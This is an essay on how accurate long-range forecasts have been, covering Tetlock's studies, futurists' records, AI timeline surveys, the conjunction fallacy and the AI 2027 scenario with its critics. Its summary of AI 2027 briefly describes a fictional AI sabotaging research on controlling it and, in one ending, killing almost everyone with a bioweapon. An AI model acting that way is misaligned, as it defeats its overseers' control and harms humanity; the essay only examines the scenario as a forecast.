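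Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 countries, from Pakistan to Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were highly educated generalists. The table compares their average Brier scores with the score of someone who always predicts no change.

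| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Everyone became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. In 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did go nuclear and 9% to the others, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and the specialists did better because they were better at telling the cases apart. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*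 expresses this as a ranking. If you picked one 25-year forecast about a country that went nuclear and one about a country that didn't, a specialist would have given the higher probability to the country that went nuclear about 97% of the time, and a generalist about 89%.

Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people understand the engineering needed to build a bomb much better than the politics that change borders. In 1997, one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006. If this explanation is right, we should trust long-range forecasts about how much computing power chips can deliver more than forecasts about which governments will restrict AI.

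The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues point out themselves. They chose slow-moving subjects so that the forecasters would have a chance of being right. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their answers had to be multiples of 10%, so 65% of all the answers were zero. The result on nuclear weapons also depends on only three countries, because no others on the list acquired them. The study is good evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show how often they can.

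### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Few old forecasts allow even this much analysis. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the problems he ran into. People who believe in long-range forecasting usually cite a few famous successes, while sceptics cite a few famous failures. Muehlhauser looked for whole collections of forecasts instead, but found it hard to learn much from them.

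Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people aged 15 and over.

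Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their calibration. Someone who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50% sure, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Usually nobody recorded what a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted, so it is hard to tell an impressive success from an easy one. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever checked how the forecasts turned out, so the forecasters probably had little reason to be careful.

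### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at this sort of prediction. To test this claim, Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories, so he was not picking them for having been right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions looking at least 30 years ahead. The fourth column of the table is a stricter count of the same data.

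| Writer | Right / wrong / ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Share right, counting those as wrong | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky rated Asimov's predictions as quite impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as poor. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel, and he got only one of 17 difficult predictions right.

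The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group of forecasters much more harshly. In *futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022), he scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists for accuracy and gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others on the list made predictions that were too vague to score.

Part of the gap comes from whose forecasts were scored. Luu accepts that the three science fiction writers would still do significantly better than his futurists under stricter rules. Much of the rest comes from the scoring rules, because Karnofsky dropped near misses while Luu counts them as misses. Luu also objects to some of the items that Arb Research marked as clearly right, including a string of questions about whether computers might make sport less exciting, which he doesn't consider a prediction.

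Scores for Kurzweil's predictions range from 3% to 86%, depending on the scoring rules. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis arrived at 86% from a list on Wikipedia, and Luu got his 7% from the same list. Volunteers also rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019; 12% of their ratings were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu rejects this count because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip, so some predictions got more ratings than others. When he used the average rating for each prediction instead, three of the 105, or about 3%, came out as "true".

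But averaging distorts the result too. If two volunteers rate a prediction "true" and a third rates it "false", the average is closest to "weakly true", so one dissenter can move a prediction out of the top category. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where only about 30% of the predictions averaged out to "false". Under either method, Kurzweil was wrong far more often than right.

A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Arb Research sensibly rated the difficulty of the predictions it studied, but it was hard to judge in 2022 what would have seemed obvious in 1964.

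Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but not that they had nothing useful to offer. A 2002 study found that about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate, and Muehlhauser thinks the two men were 90 to 95% sure of their forecasts. But Karnofsky thinks that getting nearly half of a set of bold predictions right is useful. He argues that forecasts about transformative AI would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Isaac Asimov's. He expects them to be better, because today's forecasters gather evidence, weigh arguments and state probabilities.

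Luu doubts that stating probabilities helps much when the most important input is a guess. He cites a model that Karnofsky relied on, in which the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how far the price of computing power would fall. Such a model produces an exact-looking percentage but doesn't improve the guess about prices.

Luu's most useful observation is that the poor forecasters usually applied one big idea to everything and never studied their mistakes, while the better ones knew their fields in detail and were self-critical. Kurzweil, one of the poor forecasters, wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy each year and would be adding more than a year annually within ten years. The actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, though, which makes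 that half of the comparison much weaker.

### Dates for human-level AI

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 such predictions, and the most common answer was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Good's 1962 guess of 1978, for example, was 16 years away. If people in different decades keep giving the same distance, they are probably not basing it on the state of the technology.

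Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. People often repeated the finding as proof that expertise is useless here. The correction doesn't show that the experts predicted well, but it removes the main evidence that they knew no more than anyone else.

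Published predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons why they tend to be too early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Most computer scientists surveyed by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the 1970s correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, whereas several of the best-known public predictions from before 1980 were too early.

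Surveys avoid this bias, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and the median answer was 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date partly to the time companies would need to put the machines to work. But the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

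The answers are also unstable over time. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164, so they fell by 13 and 48 years between surveys. It made sense for them to fall after the release of ChatGPT, but a 48-year change suggests that few respondents had a worked-out view of the later date. The survey is reasonable evidence that researchers came to expect AI sooner, but poor evidence for any particular year.

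*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, had four months to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's mind much. The institute later scored the tournament's short-run questions about AI and found that both groups had underestimated progress.

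The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within one to six months. According to Open Philanthropy, they did about as well on those questions a year ahead as four months ahead, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead. Good forecasters often start from how often something has happened before. That works well for elections and wars, but it may have misled the superforecasters about a technology that was improving unusually fast. The specialists presumably knew the technology better, but they still underestimated its progress.

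Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best AI system to solve 88% of the problems on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of the year, but it solved 81%. In the same survey, they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Correcting for the tournament's bias by expecting faster progress in every area would have made the bug-fixing forecast less accurate and the revenue forecast more accurate.

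### Adams, Vinge and Kokotajlo

The American historian Henry Adams gave one of the earliest dates for something like a singularity. In 1904 he noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technological change in general. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

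Nothing went to infinity in 2025. Adams's argument had nothing to do with computers, and the growth of coal mining slowed within about a decade. Even if we credit him with foreseeing the AI boom to within a few years, he was right for the wrong reasons, which gives us no grounds to trust the method again.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That prediction is still open, since no such intelligence arrived before 2005 and four years remain until 2030. He also predicted that people would have the technological means to create such intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Whether they did depends on how "technological means" is defined, so a grader could mark that prediction right or wrong.

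If the forecasters of November 2026 are right about the next year, Vinge will have been right more than thirty years in advance. That would be impressive, and his reasoning about computer hardware is much closer to how AI developed than Adams's was about coal. But one success is weaker evidence than it looks when so many people have guessed. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, and whenever it arrives, some of them are likely to be about right by luck.

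Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made more detailed forecasts covering a shorter period. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes AI progress year by year. He anticipated training runs costing more than a hundred million dollars and American controls on chip exports. He expected AI systems to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in 2022 Meta announced a system that had finished in the top tenth of players in an online league. AI has been less effective at propaganda than he feared, as he has since acknowledged.

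Kokotajlo's 2021 account deserves its good reputation, because few people at the time expected anything like what followed. But many people wrote about AI in 2021, and he became well known partly because his account held up.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with what happened and calculated a pace for each measure, where 100% means progress kept up with the story. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

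The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best AI system scores 85% on the bug-fixing test by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or at 66% of the expected pace. The result depends on which of two curves counts as the prediction, because the group's first published graph contained an error.

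The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the February data gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of method made as much difference as five more months of data. They also had to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research, because nobody can observe this directly. Their estimate was well behind the story, mainly because they now thought the speed-up at the start of 2025 was smaller than they had previously believed.

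They also graded their own work, choosing which claims to score and deciding whether the descriptive ones had come true. They judged most of those to be on pace. One such claim was that AI agents would appear in 2025 but struggle to find many users, which takes a good deal of judgment to score. To their credit, they published a spreadsheet of the numerical results, and their headline figure of 65% is not flattering. An independent grader might still have picked other measures.

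A pace of 65% would move the story's explosion from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, 75% would put it between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so in February they moved even the slower dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their description of 2025 was fairly good, but even these well-informed forecasters moved their dates by years within a few months.

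### From five years to fifty

To estimate how far their results might extend, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline in accuracy over 25 years and projected it forward. On that projection, specialists in nuclear weapons would still do better than someone who always answers 50% when forecasting a hundred years ahead. On borders, the forecasters would fall to that level just after fifty years. This supports very long-range forecasting less than it seems to, because predicting no change easily beats answering 50% when events are rare. The projection also assumes that the world will keep changing as it did between 1988 and 2022.

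Their 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. But both groups gave about 30% for the next 50 years and about 40% for the next 100, so trusting the specialists more because of their first 25 years barely changes the forecast for 2097.

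If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the ranking would have been reversed, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. Correct answers about ordinary years, however many, would not have warned anyone of this. An intelligence explosion has also never happened. If one occurs, people who have done well by expecting things to continue as usual could fail badly, while those who have predicted one for decades could look like good forecasters.

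Timing errors also grow with the length of the forecast. If progress runs at 65% of the expected pace, something forecast for two years ahead comes about a year late, while something thirty years ahead comes 16 years late. Forecasters could be right about what causes what and still be that far off, so dates several decades away need very wide ranges.

Five years of accurate forecasts would still be useful evidence of a forecaster's skill. The growth curves with exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 are almost the same after one year but differ by a factor of three and a half after five. A forecaster who correctly predicted until 2031 how much AI was speeding up its own development would have shown a real understanding of the feedback loop, and their predictions about what the loop would do next would be worth considering.

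We would learn much less from the same five years about who is right about 2060. Suppose one person expects superhuman AI to make everyone rich by then, and another expects a few companies to own nearly everything. They could still give the same probability to everything that happens until 2031, including every benchmark score, revenue figure and research speed-up. Their records would then be identical, and we would have no more reason to prefer one of them than we had in 2026.

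## Why added detail makes a forecast less probable and more convincing

When two forecasters have the same record, readers have to judge their accounts of 2060 on something else, and they tend to favor the one that is easier to picture, which is usually the more detailed one. But adding a detail can never make the whole forecast more probable, and it nearly always makes it less probable.

### The conjunction rule

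Take any two events, A and B. When A happens, B either happens too or doesn't, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

No probability is negative, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The same proof works for B, so A and B together cannot be more probable than either of them. This is the conjunction rule, and it holds even when one event would help cause the other. "A company automates its AI research in 2028, and China then steals the model" cannot be more probable than "A company automates its AI research in 2028", however natural the theft seems.

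The probability of a longer chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8^10, or about 11%, so an account of the future can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. Few people can feel the difference between 80% and 95%, but over ten steps it changes the result more than fivefold.

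### Linda, a loaded bet and the invasion of Poland

People often break this rule, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known problem, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller." When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got it right. The students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted the description, and adding feminism improves the fit.

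Respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To avoid such misreadings, Tversky and Kahneman also offered a bet without mentioning probability. Someone rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and you win $25 if the sequence you chose appears in the rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can only appear if the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

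A plausible causal link makes added detail more convincing, much as a good fit does. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this mistake when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which removed the causal link.

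Tversky and Kahneman then tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983, and in July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and the other half estimated the probability of that outcome together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means of their answers.

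| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations completely: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

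Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations would be quite likely if Russia did invade Poland, so people who think of it this way give a higher estimate for both events happening together.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension without an invasion". But this also means that no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The rule shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which is wrong. The forecasters who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the story corrected it. An extra detail can inflate an estimate, but it can also remind people of something they had overlooked.

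In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a way to detect inflated probabilities before the outcome is known. Experts worked through scenarios for several possible futures of a country and then gave each outcome a probability. The outcomes covered every possibility and only one could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to more. For example, if an expert gives 60% to a country staying united, 40% to its splitting in two and 30% to anything else, the total is 130%, so at least one number is too high. Someone who writes only one scenario can't make this check because they have no other probabilities to add.

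Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but poor for estimating its probability. They expected people to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed, because each step seems likely and each way it could fail seems unlikely. The same bias would lead readers to overestimate the chance of uninterrupted progress to superintelligence, since no single obstacle seems likely to stop it.

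### Dividing an event into stages

People who know the conjunction rule can make the opposite mistake and give a forecast too low a probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame". Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's method, which was to assume a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six chances together gives about 1.6%.

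By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. On Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination. The gap shows that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were much too low for a candidate who had passed the earlier ones. It is stronger evidence against his forecast than Trump's win, since one upset doesn't prove that his overall estimate of 2% was wrong.

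Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He mainly objects that people estimate the probability of each later stage from what they know today. He says they should imagine that the candidate has already succeeded at every earlier stage, and ask what they would have learned about the candidate by then.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would survive any given stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would survive 40% of the time. His chance at the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is exactly Silver's 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or about 11%. After four successes he is probably the strong kind, and his chance of surviving the last two has risen to 72%. (The inputs are invented, and others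 would fit the first stage equally well.)

Silver later came to a similar figure. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his review of the episode, in which he wrote that 2% had been too low but that 10 or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". According to Morris (2016), his estimate was still only 12 or 13% in early January.

People also forget that there may be several routes to the same outcome. If a ten-step route has an 11% chance of success, and four other independent routes have the same chance, the probability that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.89^5, or about 44%. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much for Silver's estimate, but it matters a great deal for AI, because a company might automate research in many different ways.

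The last problem is that people prefer moderate probabilities, because saying 95% feels arrogant while 80% feels reasonable. A sceptic can therefore divide an event into 20 stages, get agreement to 80% for each, and multiply them to reach about 1% for the whole event. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way.

That goes too far. One of his examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. Another reader, who had taken part in Tetlock's forecasting tournament, said that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put in. Listing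 routes can also mislead. Someone who thinks of ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10% is implying a 65% chance of disaster.

### How *AI 2027* came about

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed forecast of the intelligence explosion than almost any before it. In its story, AI systems at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, are close to fully automating coding by early 2027, and China steals the leading model. Within about a year, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on how to control it, and someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the AI builds up a robot economy and kills almost everyone in 2030 with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending,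 the company switches to a safer design, and its AI stays on humanity's side.

Eli Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period of the story at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it out and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and on comments from over a hundred people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

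They also state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", though they call the task impossible and compare it to predicting a third world war. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explains how they tried to reconcile accuracy with detail. On the big questions, such as how fast progress would be and whether the AI would turn against people, they chose what they thought most likely. They then filled in specifics that they knew were improbable. For instance, they had to give the AI a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls thinking the set they chose had a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

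A story that always follows the most likely next event would be too normal. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the likelier option each month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have added more surprises, though he knew that critics would attack each one.

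The conjunction rule also applies to the race ending. Lifland puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of his co-writers were close to 50%. If we use 45% for that and 15% for the AI's goals, and treat the two as independent, the chance of both is about 7%, even if everything earlier in the story has come true. They aren't independent, though, because an AI's goals affect whether it has any reason to kill people.

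But this ending can be improbable even if we are likely to lose control of AI in some other way. An AI with different goals might also take over, and it might leave people alive. Readers who multiply the steps of the story together and conclude that there is nothing to worry about are repeating Silver's mistake. Worrying more because the bioweapon is easy to picture is the mistake the forecasters made in Istanbul.

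The team's own exercises show how quickly possible futures diverge. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that players start in the story's April 2027, with a superhuman coder already built, because it is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end in superintelligence, but the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

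### The most likely year and the median

The date in the title caused a lot of confusion. It was the mode, the most likely single year for AGI. The median, the date by which there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, can be far from the mode.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
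| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

In this forecast, the most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027, but the median is near the end of 2029, and there is a 74% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive only a little before 2027 but could arrive decades after it.

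AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the real figures. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030, though the forecasters brought their dates forward again later that year. Several newspapers instead compared the story's 2027 with the output of the group's new model, which they treated as Kokotajlo's view. But 2027 was a mode, and the model's default figures at the time used Lifland's median inputs. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a note explaining the difference to the story's front page until November 2025.

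The team was partly responsible for this. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and moved to 2028 before they published. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year would have been a lot of work, so they left it as it was. A plot with a theft, an arms race and a vote has to be rewritten when the forecast changes, which takes much longer than changing a number in a spreadsheet.

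### titotal's critique

*AI 2027* came with several technical supplements, including a computer model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at the leading company do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's code and found the model badly flawed.

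The main criticism was of how the model extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In 45% of its runs, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take a total of T/(1 − 0.9), or 10T. With the model's central estimate of 4.5 months for T, the length becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting length does not appear in the formula, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach infinite task length on the same day as one that could do tasks lasting 15 minutes.

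The team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025. They argue that AI with a much shorter starting length would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who changes the starting length should also change the doubling time. They defend the curve's shape by arguing that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have no longest task, so if such an AI is possible, the measure has to reach infinity at some point.

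This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify the 10%, and small changes in that figure change the date a lot. titotal fitted two curves closely to METR's eleven data points. On one curve, the length of task that AI can complete became infinite by 2030, while on the other it had reached only a few months. The team agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

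titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI tools had made research slower a few years earlier than it would have been without them. This turned out to be a bug. The model needed to estimate how much AI would speed up research at each point between the present, when the figure was about 1.1 times, and the arrival of the superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5 times. Lifland had meant the halfway figure to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the predicted date by nine months.

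Other corrections followed, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. Together they moved the median in this version of the model, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team points out that 30% is still high enough to take seriously and that corrections on this scale are normal in a young field.

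This affected the story less than it might seem, because the model had never determined the story's dates. Lifland says the team took the figures for computing power more or less directly from their research, but the timeline forecast was mainly an explanation of their reasoning. The team had chosen the year first, and the model agreed with it partly because of a bug, though many readers would have taken the agreement as a sign that two methods had reached the same answer. A graph that the team published and shared widely also did not come from the model.

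titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The team replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that people can't avoid assumptions about AGI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which pays off over decades, is betting on how soon AI will be able to do a lawyer's job, whether or not they put a number on it. But a published model can also make a guess look like a measurement, and this one did so until someone checked the code.

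The critics and defenders agreed more than the tone of their argument suggests. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models but accepts much of the critique. Its writer had already experimented with the code and set the chance of the ever-faster curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal and remarked that posting a long, wrong answer online is the way to get such thoughtful criticism.

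### Testable detail and false precision

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their level of detail by arguing that writing out the whole story helps the writer notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right.

The slowdown ending is good evidence for the first claim. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the problem of controlling AI in two or three months. They couldn't make one believable, because it required governments to cooperate in ways that seemed unrealistic. Someone who had written only "governments may need to slow down" might never have noticed this problem. The difficulty could reflect the limits of the team's imagination as much as facts about the world, but other writers can try to do better.

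The second claim is true of some details and false of others. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the predictions for 2025 because they were mostly numbers with dates, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later found that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the story's pace. titotal could also test the code, and found the bug by running it. The plot of the later years is much harder to test. If no committee votes on a slowdown in 2027, the team can fairly say they never thought that particular vote was likely, so its absence would tell us almost nothing about their views.

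Such details still influence readers. When AXRP's host asked about the two years between superintelligence and the biological weapon, Lifland said the team had not thought much about the exact timing, though the gap looks like a considered estimate. He was also disappointed by how few good alternative stories people wrote in response, although the team had offered prizes for them. If there had been several rival stories, each with a probability attached, readers could have checked whether the probabilities added up to more than one, as those of Tetlock's experts did.

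Another defence is that a detailed story is a sample from the range of possible futures, much as an example hand can show a beginner how poker works even though the beginner is unlikely to be dealt it. That is a sensible use of detail, but it is hard to reconcile with a front page that describes the story as the team's "best guess" and a title that names a year.

The charge of false precision is fair for much of what happens after April 2027, but weak for the period before it, where the details are mostly measurable quantities. The team could have answered most of this criticism by printing their own probabilities next to the relevant passages. A reader who saw "10 to 20%" beside the passage on the AI's goals could enjoy the rest of the story without mistaking it for the most probable future.

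## What scenarios can do without probabilities

Probabilities would make a story like *AI 2027* easier to judge, but many scenario writers deliberately leave them out. In scenario planning, an organisation writes several accounts of the future and asks how its plans would fare in each. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay about threats to humanity's survival, recommends this method for AI because neither AI expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions. But it isn't obvious how a list of things that might happen could help someone decide what to do.

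### From RAND to Shell

WikiEducator's *A brief history* traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn's work in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn studied nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no record from which to calculate the odds. Instead, he wrote out ways a war might start and spread, and asked what each government could do at each point.

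Pierre Wack took up the idea at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where he developed the company's method with a colleague, Edward Newland (Harvard Business Review, 2013). In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) objects to forecasts partly because they are often right while the world stays much the same, so companies come to rely on them, and they then fail at the turning points. In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent forecasters predicted a median of 2.1% growth for the US economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

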